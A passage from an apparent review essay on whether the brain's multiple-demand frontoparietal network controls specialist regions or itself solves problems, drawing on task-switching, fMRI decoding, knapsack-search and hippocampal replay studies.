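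The missing orientation and identity signals matter more for routing. To broadcast the number 27, the workspace has to carry 27 itself, not just the fact that there is a number. If the prefrontal cortex holds only broad categories, perhaps it opens a path between specialists and the details travel along that path without passing through the prefrontal cortex, as in Miller and Cohen's railway analogy. Dehaene replies that the recordings were too coarse. When monkeys passively watched a rapid stream of pictures, researchers could tell from groups of prefrontal neurons which of 10 to 15 pictures the animal was seeing. The Cogitate participants also never needed the orientation of a stimulus, so their results are only weak evidence about what the network carries when a task depends on it.

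In the same study, adding prefrontal data to data from the back of the cortex did not improve decoding of category or orientation, and sometimes made it worse. Ferrante and colleagues note that this is compatible with workspace theory, in which prefrontal workspace neurons broadcast information without adding any. If that were true of the whole MD network, the controller reading would be right. But looking at pictures requires no problem solving, so the experiment did not test whether the prefrontal cortex adds information when there is a problem to solve.

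### Is the workspace the MD network?

The multiple-demand network and the proposed global neuronal workspace both include dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex and part of the anterior cingulate. Both theories predict more activity in new or difficult tasks than in routine ones. In a study that Dehaene reviews, prefrontal activity was weak when people merely noticed faces, but it spread across a large frontoparietal network when the faces mattered to the task.

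But Mashour and colleagues say that the anterior temporal cortex, posterior cingulate and precuneus may be equally important hubs of the workspace, and the last two belong mostly to the default mode network. Levinson and colleagues scanned people as they tried to recognize very faint pictures. Recognition raised frontoparietal activity and lowered default mode activity, yet the researchers could decode the picture's category from both. Content therefore reaches regions that the definition of the MD network excludes. The workspace is also a population of neurons scattered through many areas, whereas researchers define the MD network as the voxels that respond to difficulty. The Cogitate study varied what people saw and whether it was relevant, but not task difficulty. Equating the MD network with the workspace is therefore an inference from anatomy, and at best the MD network is a large part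 of the workspace.

Ignition is close to all-or-none, while MD activity rises by degrees as a task gets harder, but this difference is easier to explain. A harder sum may take more ignitions, or longer ones, and fMRI would show these as a stronger signal because it blurs activity over several seconds. The Cogitate recordings fit this idea, since information about faces and objects lasted longer in the prefrontal cortex when it was relevant to the task. However, a region that worked out each intermediate result itself would also be more active during a longer sum.

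## Does the network set tasks up or keep working through them?

Switching between mental operations takes time. In 1927 Jersild gave people columns of two-digit numbers and found that they took longer when they alternated between adding 6 and subtracting 3 than when they repeated one operation. The delay may be the time the brain needs to put in place a new *task set*, the configuration of attention, rules and response mappings for one task. The MD network could contribute mainly during these switches and then leave the task to specialist regions, or it could stay involved throughout each step.

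### The cost of switching

Farooqui and Manly (2018) give typical figures in *We do as we construe*. Their participants saw two numbers that differed in value and font size, and a coloured frame indicated whether to pick the smaller value or the smaller font. In one condition, people took 792 milliseconds when the rule was the same as on the previous trial and 920 when it had changed. The difference of 128 milliseconds is the *switch cost*.

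Jersild's comparison mixed the switch cost with the effect of keeping two tasks in mind, which people had to do only when they alternated. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, avoided this with a design called alternating runs. A letter and a digit, such as A7, appeared together in one quarter of the screen, and the position moved one quarter clockwise on every trial. In the upper two quarters people judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the lower two whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. They did two digit trials, then two letter trials, and so on, always knowing what came next. The switch cost is the extra time they took on the first trial of each pair compared with the second.

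The switch cost fell as the pause before the next stimulus grew to 0.6 seconds, so people could evidently use the pause to prepare. Even with a 1.2-second pause, a large cost remained, but only on the first trial of the new task. Researchers call this the residual switch cost.

Fading of the old task is unlikely to be the only reason the pause helped. Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), in their review *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, cite Rogers and Monsell's finding that longer pauses reduced the switch cost when the pause was constant through a block of trials, but not when it varied at random. Fading should not depend on whether people can predict the pause, but preparation might.

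### Reconfiguration, carry-over or memory

Rogers and Monsell attributed the switch cost to reconfiguring the task set, which happens partly in advance and partly only when a relevant stimulus arrives. Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001), in *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching*, tried to identify the stages of this process. In four experiments, people classified geometric objects or did arithmetic, either alternating between tasks or repeating one. Complex rules raised the switch cost, and a visual cue showing which task came next lowered it.

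Rubinstein and colleagues found that complex rules increased the switch cost, and that a cue reduced it by the same amount whether the rules were simple or complex. Cues and rule complexity therefore probably affect separate stages, and they proposed two. *Goal shifting* replaces the old goal with the new one, and a cue speeds it up. *Rule activation* loads the rules for the new task, which takes longer when they are complex. On this model, goal shifting can happen in advance, but rule activation has to wait for the stimulus, which would explain the residual cost.

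Allport, Styles and Hsieh (1994) argued that the cost of switching comes from interference instead. The previous task set stays active for a while and competes with the new one, which they called task-set inertia. This helps explain why switching was harder in Rogers and Monsell's experiments when the stimulus included a character that belonged to the other task. It also explains why, in some experiments with Stroop words, people lose more time returning to reading the word than returning to naming the ink, although reading is easier. Naming the ink requires people to hold back reading, and the restraint carries over. A pure reconfiguration account would more naturally predict the opposite, and Rubinstein and colleagues did find signs that rule activation takes longer when people switch to the less familiar task.

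Carry-over explains the abrupt recovery less well. If the old task faded gradually, the second trial of a run should also be slow, but in predictable runs it usually isn't. When tasks come in random order, however, people keep getting faster over several repetitions.

Logan and Bundesen (2003) proposed an account with no switching process, in which people read the cue on every trial, combine it with the stimulus and retrieve the answer from memory. People read a cue faster when it has just appeared, and if each task has only one cue, the cue repeats only when the task does. Researchers can test this account by giving each task two cues, such as blue and red for odd or even, so that the cue can change while the task stays the same. Logan and Bundesen found that a change of cue alone produced much of the apparent switch cost. But in the alternating-runs design, the cue is the stimulus's position,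 which changes on every trial, so cue repetition can't explain the cost there. *An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects* extends the memory approach with a model that aims to produce switch costs without a controller that reconfigures anything.

One finding favours retrieval over a process that occurs only at switches. Altmann (2004), in *Advance Preparation in Task Switching*, gave some people 0.1 seconds between cue and stimulus and others 0.9 seconds. The group with more time was faster on every kind of trial, but its switch cost was no smaller. The cost shrank only when the same people experienced both intervals. Preparation therefore seems to happen on repeated trials too, so a controller would have work to do even when the task stays the same.

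Most researchers now combine the two explanations. *Task switching* (2003), a review, attributed the cost to both carry-over and time spent on reconfiguration. *Exploring the ERP trace of task-set control*, a recent study of electrical brain responses, also treats them as compatible. The cause of the residual cost is less settled. De Jong (2000) argued that people prepare fully on some trials and not at all on others, so the average combines the two kinds of trial. Paying people to respond quickly hardly raised the share of prepared trials. In one study, showing the cue for as little as 64 milliseconds nearly removed the residual cost, perhaps because people had to use the cue at once, but another study still found a substantial cost with brief cues. The residual cost is therefore a poor measure of how long any control process takes.

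### What the network does at each step

Rule-switching scans by Assem and colleagues showed that the MD network is active at switches. But this is consistent with all three explanations, since installing a new task set, overcoming an old one and retrieving an answer with an unfamiliar cue are all harder than repeating a task.

Switching experiments also don't test how people choose their next goal, which is where the two readings of the network differ most. Rubinstein and colleagues describe Duncan's 1986 model, in which the frontal lobes keep a list of goals and update it by means-ends analysis, the method used by the General Problem Solver. A separate store of condition-action rules carries out the individual operations. On that model, choosing the next goal is problem solving, but in a switching experiment a cue or a fixed order supplies the goal, so people only have to act on it.

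*Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* (Wen, Duncan and Mitchell, 2020) used longer tasks that people had to carry out from memory. Forty-two people learned six everyday routines of four steps each. For example, the steps for making a stew were taking food from the fridge, washing vegetables, chopping them and cooking. In the scanner, a cue named the routine. People then spent nine seconds on each step, finding the picture for that step among four in each of three successive displays. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next.

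MD activity stayed above its resting level throughout the routine and peaked at the start of every step. The first peak was the largest, and the peaks grew from the second step to the fourth. Activity also rose gradually between the peaks, but across most of the brain, whereas the growing peaks were specific to the MD network. People were slowest on the first of the three displays in each step, as the work on switch costs would predict.

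Wen and colleagues then compared the patterns of activity across voxels for different steps and routines. MD patterns differed according to the picture people were looking for and the position of the step in the routine. They did not detectably differ between routines once the researchers had accounted for pictures and positions. Patterns in the default mode network did differ between routines, and the difference between the two networks was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The effect in the default mode network was small, though, and no single region within it showed a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

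These results count against the idea that the MD network sets up a task once and then stops contributing. It seems to reorganize at each step, as Duncan's account of attentional episodes requires. But the results don't fit easily with the idea that the network also holds the overall plan, since it seemed to represent "chop vegetables, step three" more clearly than "make a stew". A controller could work this way if another part of the brain signaled which step came next.

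### Whole episodes as units

Farooqui and Manly looked for signs that people install something larger than the rule for one trial. They asked 15 people to count trials silently in threes or fives while doing the task with the coloured frames. The rule changed unpredictably, and the counting had no bearing on the answers. Its purpose was to make people treat each group of trials as one task. The average response times for groups of five were as follows, in milliseconds:

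| Position in the group | Rule changed | Rule repeated | Switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,084 | 1,058 | 26 |
| 2 | 920 | 792 | 128 |
| 3 | 871 | 791 | 80 |
| 4 | 870 | 783 | 87 |
| 5 | 903 | 814 | 89 |

The first trial of each group was the slowest, and it was about 80 milliseconds slower in groups of five than in groups of three. People did not make more errors on that trial, but they did after a change of rule. The switch cost also nearly vanished at the boundary between groups, where it was not reliably different from zero over both group sizes (the 95% interval ran from −19 to 54 milliseconds).

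Farooqui and Manly conclude that people assemble a "program" for the whole episode at its start, and that longer episodes need bigger programs. Replacing one program with the next also resets the rules for individual trials, so a repeated rule has no advantage over a new one. Earlier studies found the same pattern with memorized lists of tasks, but people in this study could not have memorized the order.

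The missing switch cost has a simpler explanation. The frame and the numbers were already on the screen during the long first response, so people could have changed rules while something else, such as restarting the count, delayed their answer. Rogers and Monsell's results show that people do use spare time this way. The missing cost therefore doesn't establish that a higher-level program did the refreshing, although the longer delay before longer groups does suggest that people prepare for the whole episode.

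### Less activity before harder episodes

If the MD network installs these programs, it should be more active at the start of an episode that needs a complicated one. Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*. Their group, which includes Farooqui, ran four fMRI experiments and one that measured pupil size, which normally increases with mental effort.

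| Experiment | Harder episodes | Easier episodes | MD activity at the start of the harder ones | MD activity later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | Match each spoken letter with the one three back | Match it with the one before | Lower | Higher |
| 2 (30 people) | Compare similar, faintly raised shapes by touch | Compare clearly different shapes | Slightly lower | Higher |
| 3 (43 people in two groups) | Count the pictures that match the one three back | Judge each picture separately, without counting | Fell, where the other group's rose | Climbed higher |
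| 4 (30 people) | Remember the angles of two lines during another task | Remember one line | Lower in most regions | Higher at the next step |

In the third experiment, another 17 people counted how many pictures matched the one shown two earlier, in sequences of six pictures instead of nine. Their MD activity dipped less at the start than it did in the group with the longer, harder count. In the first two experiments, MD regions also became more active at the end of harder episodes than at the end of easier ones. Gezici and colleagues suggest that the extra activity came from the brain dismantling a larger program.

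The evidence varies in quality. In the letter task, people doing the harder version had nothing to compare until the fourth letter and just pressed a button after each of the first three. In the easier version they started comparing at the second letter. The harder episodes therefore began with fewer decisions, which could account for at least part of the dip. The touch experiment avoids this problem because people had to compare shapes on every trial, but its result was the weakest. The data were only 1.5 times as likely if the effect of difficulty changed between the start and the rest of the episode as if it did not, although a follow-up test found lower activity at the start. The third experiment mainly compares groups whose tasks differed in several ways. People who judged each picture separately also pressed a button on each trial and could look for as long as they liked.

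The fourth experiment provides the strongest evidence. People pressed a button to begin, then saw one or two lines and memorized their angles. They then saw two more lines, recalled the angle of one of those, and finally recalled the angle of an original line. Holding more in memory normally increases MD activity, so the usual account predicts a stronger response to two lines than to one at the first step. Most MD regions instead responded less to two lines. At the second step, when everyone saw two new lines, these regions responded more in the harder episodes, which had begun with two lines.

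In the fourth experiment, some regions were less active in harder episodes at the third step and more active at the fourth. Gezici and colleagues had not predicted this pattern. They suggest that the start of recall may have begun another episode.

In the fifth experiment, 30 people did the same line task while a camera tracked their pupils. At the first step, their pupils were smaller when they saw two lines than when they saw one. At the second step, their pupils were larger in the harder episodes. The displays were equally bright, and the difference was greatest just before the lines appeared and just after they vanished, so the extra line itself probably didn't cause it. People whose pupils shrank more at the start of harder episodes also tended to make larger errors when they recalled the original lines. Gezici and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect isn't merely visual,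 but it could also mean that some people engaged less with the harder episodes from the start.

### Does the network install the program?

The results challenge Duncan's 2010 proposal that MD cortex defines and controls the parts of structured mental programs, at least if "defines" includes building the whole program at the start. They also challenge an older view that cingulo-opercular regions start tasks and maintain goals while frontoparietal regions control attention from moment to moment. Gezici and colleagues found the same dip in both groups of regions. Together with Wen and colleagues' finding about the default mode network, this suggests that the MD network may execute a program that other regions supply.

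The large response that Wen and colleagues found at the start of a routine may be compatible with the dip that Gezici and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compared the start of an episode with rest, whereas Gezici and colleagues mostly compared the start of a harder episode with the start of an easier one. A region could become more active at the start of every episode and still respond less before the harder ones. Wen and colleagues also separately modelled the cue that named the routine, so their response to the first step may not include the effort of recalling the routine.

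Those who think the MD network sets tasks up have several replies. One is that it does so before the episode starts. In the letter task, people heard which version came next and then waited more than four seconds on average before pressing the button. Gezici and colleagues note that people waited equally long before harder and easier episodes, but equal waits don't guarantee equal activity. They also cite earlier work in which the cue for a more demanding memory task already reduced MD activity, and in their own experiment the pupils differed before the lines appeared. For the reply to hold, MD activity would have to rise during a period that those measurements missed.

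A better reply is that the network may be no less involved when it is less active. Gezici and colleagues suggest that the brain installs a program by adjusting the strength of connections, which would suppress irrelevant activity and so lower the fMRI signal. Duncan's distinction between an active foreground and a latent background in a mental model allows for something similar, since the MD network could hold the program in its connections while few of its neurons fire. This reply preserves the claim, but if the network can do more work with either more or less activity, researchers can no longer infer how much work it is doing from the size of its response. The weaker response that Tschentscher and colleagues found for the harder rule task raised the same problem.

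The dip was also widespread and came with a change in pupil size, which reflects the state of brainstem systems that adjust activity across the whole cortex. The dip could therefore be a general change of state that accompanies the start of a demanding task. If so, it would show little about which region installs the program.

### A timing test

A more informative experiment would record brain activity between the time people learn what a task is and the time they start it. Researchers could vary how much people have to plan while keeping the first step identical, and use electrodes, which track activity in milliseconds. If MD regions represented the order of the steps before any other region did, and more strongly for longer plans, they would be good candidates for setting up the task. If another region represented the order first and MD regions represented only the current step, the MD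 network would look more like the part that puts the plan into effect.

A controller might well install a program without working out its contents. Whether the network only sets up each step or also works through it can be tested within a single step. Suppose people have to calculate 37 − 10 and then add either 1 or 7, knowing in advance which it will be. Adding 7 should take longer but need little extra setting up, so a network that only sets up each step should be active for about the same time in both cases. But a longer MD response to adding 7 would not be enough to show that the network calculates, because a controller might also have to maintain top-down bias until the specialist region finishes.

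Where the intermediate result appears first would be better evidence. If the MD network is a controller, 27 should be readable from regions specialized for number before it is readable from the MD network, which then passes it on or uses it to choose the next step. If the network is a problem solver, 27 should appear there first. The same comparison would work for a puzzle in which people have to find the next subgoal themselves. If the subgoal appeared in MD activity before anywhere else, the network would be doing more than installing steps it had received. None of the experiments on switching or episodes tests this, because people already knew the possible steps and fMRI is too slow to show which region had the result first.

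## Are answers computed in the network or in specialist regions?

Researchers can take many kinds of problems, make the reasoning harder while keeping the content similar, and see which regions respond. If the MD network works out answers in general, it should respond every time, whereas if specialist regions work them out, the responding region should change with the kind of problem. Scans so far show some of both patterns.

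### Sentences, code and sums

Understanding sentences is the clearest case of specialist regions computing the answer. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026) cites evidence that MD areas do not retrieve word meanings, build grammatical structure or combine meanings. Some studies have found MD activity when perceiving or understanding language took unusual effort, which is when a controller would be most useful.

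Computer code has a grammar and conveys meaning, so it could plausibly use the language regions too. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, with 24 people who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for young children. People predicted the output of a short program or solved the same problem described in a sentence. For example, a program might add up the first three numbers in a list, and the matching sentence would describe that sum. In both groups, the MD network responded more strongly to code than to sentences, even though people generally took longer over the sentences. The language network responded more strongly to the sentences.

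Ivanova and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 MD regions they examined responded more to Python than to the matching sentences, but none specialized in code. Both versions require the same calculation, so the extra MD activity probably comes from interpreting the code, not from calculating the result. The MD network seems to take on this work because the brain has no specialist region for it.

Long practice doesn't seem to shift processing out of the network. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020) analysed scans of 15 programmers with at least five years' experience, and code still engaged a frontoparietal network. The responding areas overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, with those for mathematics. Miller and Cohen's theory predicts that practice reduces the need for prefrontal bias. These results are only mild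 evidence against it, because every new program is a new problem even for an expert.

Arithmetic is harder to assign to either the MD network or specialist regions. It strongly engages the network, but part of the response is in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe that researchers treat both as an MD region and as a specialist region for number. Activity there could therefore support either view.

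### Finding a rule and drawing a conclusion

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of reasoning in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. In the *induction* task, people saw a list of numbers and a changed version of it, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. At least two rules fit this example. The first copies the last number to the front, and the second puts a mirror image in front of the list, with the first number in the middle. A longer list tells them apart, since 8, 6, 3 would become 3, 8, 6, 3 under the first rule and 3, 6, 8, 6, 3 under the second. People therefore had to propose rules and test them on new lists. In the control condition, the researchers told them the rule and they only had to apply it.

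In the *deduction* task, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. An easy problem might be "If the box is red, it is empty. The box is red. So it is empty." A harder one might be "If the box is red, it is empty. The box is not empty. So it is not red." In a third task, people picked which of four geometric patterns did not fit with the others.

| Comparison | Language network | MD network |
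|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule, against applying a known one | Slight increase | Strong increase |
| Hard patterns, against easy ones | No reliable change | Strong increase |
| Hard deductions, against easy ones | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Finding a rule engaged the MD network much more strongly than applying one. This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the proposing and scoring of possible answers, so it is some of the best imaging evidence that the network is a general problem solver. However, finding a rule also takes more effort and requires people to keep more in mind.

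The deduction result is a problem for both readings. The hard and easy deductions differed in accuracy and response time, but the MD network's response did not differ between them. Harder deductions should have given a general problem solver more to work out and required a general controller to supply more bias. Several other frontal and parietal areas did respond more to the harder deductions.

*A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025) describes a network of frontal areas that is separate from the MD, language, physical reasoning and social reasoning networks. This network responds during deduction, induction, matrix problems, multiplication and division. An earlier poster by Kean, Fung and colleagues (2024), *Deduction and Induction Dissociate in the Human Brain*, reported only weak responses to induction in the deduction areas. If the later result holds,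 the MD network's response to rule-finding is weaker evidence that it finds the rule, because the formal reasoning network also responds to this kind of problem and could be finding the rule instead.

Monti (2009) found a similar mixture of shared and specialized areas when comparing logical inferences with inferences based on the grammar of a sentence. Logic alone engaged two frontal areas, grammar alone engaged language regions, and both engaged a common set of frontoparietal "support" areas. This fits the controller reading, in which the shared areas support inferences computed in other regions. Kean and colleagues are cautious about this evidence, because language tasks of that kind also engage areas that respond to general effort.

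### Predicting what objects will do

Physical reasoning shows how a specialist system can look like part of the MD network. In a 2016 experiment by Jason Fischer and colleagues, people watched unstable towers of blocks and judged either where the blocks would fall or which colour was more common. Predicting the fall engaged frontal and parietal areas close to the MD network. In 2020 Ivanova and colleagues described the MD network as broadly supporting physical reasoning, but by 2026 Kean and colleagues attributed it to a separate system.

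*Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* (2026) reviews the evidence for a specialist system for physical reasoning. Frontal and parietal regions respond when people watch films or read stories about physical interactions, as well as when they make predictions. Regions of frontoparietal cortex also carry information about an object's mass, which matters for predicting its motion but for few other tasks. This system may partly overlap with the multiple-demand (MD) network, since one physical-reasoning area lies in a part of the left frontal cortex that also contains MD regions. But neighbouring regions are easy to mistake for a shared one, as happened when averaging across people blurred language and MD regions together.

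### What the network's activity patterns carry

Decoding can reveal what information a region carries as well as how active it is. In *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the 37 scans in which people updated memory, switched between rules or cancelled a button press. The pictures showed faces in some blocks and buildings in others. The researchers measured how much the activity pattern in each of the 360 cortical areas changed with the task and with the type of picture.

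In the core MD areas, the pattern depended far more on the task than on whether the stimulus was a face or a building. In data simulated to match these areas, the distance between two tasks was about seven times the distance between faces and buildings. No other network separated the tasks as strongly. Visual cortex and areas right next to the MD core separated faces from buildings much better than the core did. This roughly fits the controller reading, which predicts that the MD network represents the task and other regions represent the stimulus.

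However, the three tasks differed in many ways, including how often people made mistakes. People got about 71% of trials right in the stopping task and 92% in the switching task, so error rates could partly explain why the patterns differed.

Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar (2026), in *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, studied when different kinds of information appear. Thirty people did a task during fMRI, and another group had already done the same task during MEG, which tracks activity in milliseconds. A stimulus appeared in one of four positions, two on each side of the screen, and people pressed one of four buttons depending on its position and on which of two rules a coloured cue indicated. The difficult part was telling apart the two positions on each side, because they overlapped.

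Visual cortex distinguished left from right better than it distinguished the two positions on the same side. MD regions tended to do the opposite, although the difference was reliable in only one frontal region. Most MD regions also encoded the rule, but only the intraparietal sulcus reliably encoded the response.

The researchers then combined the two datasets to estimate when each region carried information about the rule. The signal peaked about 385 milliseconds before the button press in the intraparietal sulcus, about 300 milliseconds before it in the other MD regions, and only 130 milliseconds before it in early visual cortex. This order suggests that the MD network sends the rule, or a bias based on it, back to visual areas. But each time is a single estimate from group averages, with no measure of uncertainty. The method also found rule information in all the MD regions about 2.5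 seconds before the press, although people took only 1.7 seconds on average to respond. On a typical trial the cue had not yet appeared at that point, so some of the early signal can't be about the rule.

### Why a readable answer is not a computed one

A region may carry an answer because it worked it out or because another region sent it. Shashidhara and colleagues could distinguish both the tasks and the types of picture from the activity of every one of 360 cortical areas. The same analysis found nothing in the fluid-filled ventricles, so noise in the method is an unlikely explanation. Reading information from a region's activity therefore doesn't prove that the region computed it, since that would mean all 360 areas computed both the task and the type of picture.

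Links to behaviour don't settle where answers are computed either. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the MD network carried incorrect information when people gave incorrect responses. This shows that the information is relevant to what people do, but a region that received a wrong answer from elsewhere would show the same pattern.

A better sign of computing is that a region combines its inputs into something new. Suppose one rule in a button-pressing task assigns inner positions to inner fingers, and the other rule swaps them:

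| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner position | Inner finger | Outer finger |
| Outer position | Outer finger | Inner finger |

A region might have one voxel that is active for inner positions and another that is active for Rule 1. The patterns are then (1, 1) and (0, 0) when the answer is an inner finger, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) when it is an outer finger. Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5), so any weighted sum of the two voxels has the same average for both answers. A linear classifier relies on such a sum, so it could read the position and the rule from this region but not the finger. It could read the finger only if the region also had cells that respond to a combination, such as an inner position under Rule 1.

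Shashidhara and colleagues looked for codes that combine task and picture. If a region codes the two independently, the distance between two conditions that differ in both should equal the sum of the two separate distances. If it has a unique code for each combination, the distance should be half that sum. The measured distance was at least 0.95 times the sum in every network, including the MD core, which was no different from the rest, so the codes were almost entirely independent. This is weak evidence against the MD network computing answers, because fMRI can miss combined codes in single neurons, like those that Asaad, Rainer and Miller found in monkeys.

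In the button task, the intraparietal sulcus carried information about the response. The response depended on both position and rule, so the region held the result of combining them. But Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues examined only multiple-demand and visual regions, so the motor system might have combined position and rule first.

### Searching for a solution in the scanner

In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) scanned people while they worked on the knapsack problem, which requires search. People see several items, each with a value and a weight, and decide whether any combination reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. The problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that checking a proposed combination is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case as the number of items grows.

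Suppose the limit is 9 grams and the items are these:

| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 2 g |
| B | $11 | 4 g |
| C | $12 | 5 g |
| D | $4 | 9 g |

Four items give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, including the empty bag. Only three of those with more than one item stay within the limit: A and B ($21), A and C ($22), and B and C ($23). How much search the problem takes depends on the target:

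| Target | Share of total value ($37) | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | 0.38 | Yes | Any of the three pairs will do |
| $23 | 0.62 | Yes | Only B and C will do |
| $24 | 0.65 | No | Every pair falls short |
| $33 | 0.89 | No | Only D could be left out, and A, B and C weigh 11 g |

A natural strategy is to start with the item that has the most value per gram. With a target of $23, the solver takes A and then B, which total $21 and leave no room for C. The solver then has to give up A, even though it has the most value per gram, and try other pairs. This is search in the sense used here. With a target of $24, the solver has to rule out every pair before answering no.

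Franco and colleagues set the difficulty using the target's share of the total value. When the share is low, nearly every random problem has a solution, and when it is high, almost none does. The hardest problems lie in between, where about half have a solution. This measure, *typical-case complexity*, doesn't depend on how a person solves the problem. All the problems in the experiment had six items, and so 64 combinations.

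Twenty people each solved 56 of these problems in a 7-tesla scanner, whose magnetic field is more than twice as strong as that of the 3-tesla scanners common in this research. They saw the items for 3 seconds, then the limit and target as well for 22 seconds, and then had 2 seconds to answer yes or no. They were right 78% of the time, less often on the harder problems. Whether the right answer was yes or no made no difference to their accuracy. The researchers divided the 22 seconds into quarters:

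| Quarter | More active for harder problems | Less active for harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing reliable | Nothing reliable |
| 2 | Nothing reliable | Angular gyrus (in the parietal lobe) on both sides, several frontal areas |
| 3 | Left intraparietal sulcus, frontal areas on both sides, cerebellum | Right angular gyrus |
| 4 | Right anterior insula, dorsal anterior cingulate, right intraparietal sulcus, left precentral gyrus, visual areas | Two frontal areas |

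The late increases include several parts of the MD network, as expected if the network searches for answers. But people had 22 seconds for every problem, including the easy ones, and someone who found the answer after 12 seconds could stop thinking. The late difference may therefore be between people who were still working and people who had finished. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus rose quickly, stayed high and then fell at a time that varied with the problem's difficulty. Franco and colleagues accept that time spent on the task could explain the late increases, which would fit either view of the network. They add that when people stop may depend on how confident they are.

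The lower activity in the second quarter is harder to interpret. Franco and colleagues suggest that evidence for an answer builds up faster on easy problems. They also found, to their surprise, that activity in some regions differed between problems with and without a solution in the first 5.5 seconds, before people should have known the answer. Different strategies might explain this, but people would have had to choose them almost at once.

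The study also tested whether activity in one region predicted later activity in another. Influence seemed to run both ways between the insula, the anterior cingulate and the intraparietal sulcus, but it did not change with difficulty. If a controller were steering the number regions harder on difficult problems, this coupling might have changed. Franco and colleagues note that the measure tracks how reliably activity in one region follows activity in another, not signal strength, so it could miss a stronger signal along the same route.

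### More activity without more to search

MD activity can rise even when the problem stays the same. In *Progressive Recruitment of the Frontoparietal Multiple-demand System with Increased Task Complexity* (2019), a study from Duncan's group, people planned a route through a maze. The researchers increased complexity by combining two simple tasks. They added time pressure by making the maze fade during planning, and on some of those trials they also offered a chance of a substantial reward. The simple tasks engaged only the rear parts of the MD network, but complexity, time pressure and reward all increased activity across the network.

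Rewards and time limits do not add routes to a maze. Müller and colleagues interpret the result as a greater need for integration in demanding and motivating tasks, but more focused attention would also explain it. *Naturalistic spatial education engages distinct neural processes for mental rotation, cognitive load* (2026) similarly raises the possibility that MD activity reflects difficulty or effort rather than one unified mechanism.

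A stronger MD response to a harder knapsack problem is therefore not enough to show that the network is searching. It may still be searching, since people might compare more routes when money is at stake, and a fading maze has to be remembered.

### Separating finding an answer from holding its parts

A more decisive experiment would keep the contents of the problem the same and change who does each job. With the knapsack problem, researchers could use three versions:

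| Version | Who proposes combinations | Who adds up values and weights | Who remembers the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The participant | The participant | The participant |
| Check | The screen | The participant | The participant |
| Hold | The screen | The screen | The participant |

In the Find version, people would tap the items they were considering, which would record each combination and its timing. In the other two versions, new participants would see the same combinations in the same order and at the same pace, so everyone would work with the same items, totals and answer.

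Finding is harder than holding, so researchers would need to track specific information with electrodes or MEG instead of comparing overall activity. In the Check version, a total such as $23 is not on the screen, so some brain region has to calculate it. As in the test proposed for 37 − 10, researchers would check whether the total appeared first in frontal MD regions or in number regions. The Hold version would provide a baseline because it shows the total on the screen. If the total appeared in number regions and then in frontal MD regions, with about the same delay in both versions, the frontal regions would more likely be receiving it than calculating it. In the Find version, researchers should be able to decode the next combination from brain activity before the tap, and they would check which regions represented it first.

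TMS pulses to a frontal MD region could then test whether it is necessary for each job. If the region only holds the items and the goal, the pulses should impair performance on all three versions. If it also proposes combinations, they should impair Find most, for instance by making people return to combinations they had already rejected. Pulses to a region outside the network would show how much of that impairment came from Find being the hardest version.

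## Where planning happens: hippocampus or prefrontal cortex

The knapsack problem requires search, but its items can go into the bag in any order. A maze or the Tower of Hanoi requires planning, because each move determines which moves can come next. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for forming new memories, is one candidate for generating these sequences, and it lies outside the MD network. Planning fits the controller reading if the hippocampus generates routes and the MD network only controls when it does so. It fits the problem-solver reading if prefrontal neurons compute the route themselves and those neurons belong to the MD network.

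### Hippocampal replay

Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are "place cells", each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. While the rat rests, these cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path, which is called replay. According to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a replay lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whereas running the same path takes seconds.

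To detect a replay, researchers first record where each cell fires while the rat moves. They then use that map to infer a position from the spikes that occur while the rat is still. Suppose cell A fires 50 times a second at the left end of a track and 5 times a second at the right end, and cell B does the opposite. If A fires once and B stays silent in a 20-millisecond window, the left end is 50/5 = 10 times as likely as the right, which gives it a probability of 10/11, or 91%.

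Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, repeated this calculation every 5 milliseconds during bursts of activity, using up to 250 cells at once. They counted a burst as a path only if the inferred position moved in small steps and ended at least 40 cm from where it began. Four rats produced 2,028 of these paths over two days each, lasting about a tenth of a second on average. When the researchers shuffled the cells' identities or firing locations, the same bursts hardly ever met the criteria.

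The rats searched for chocolate milk in a square arena with 36 wells. On every second trip the milk was in a "home" well, which stayed the same within a day but changed from day to day. On the other trips it was in a random well that the rat had to find. No random well repeated in the first 19 trials of each day, so each trip home in those trials started from a new well.

Replays that occurred away from home ended at the home well more often than at any other well, even though the rats had spent more time in some other parts of the arena. They also followed the path the rat was about to take more closely than the path it had arrived by. This was true even in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, its replays tended to follow that route, and the home well featured less in them.

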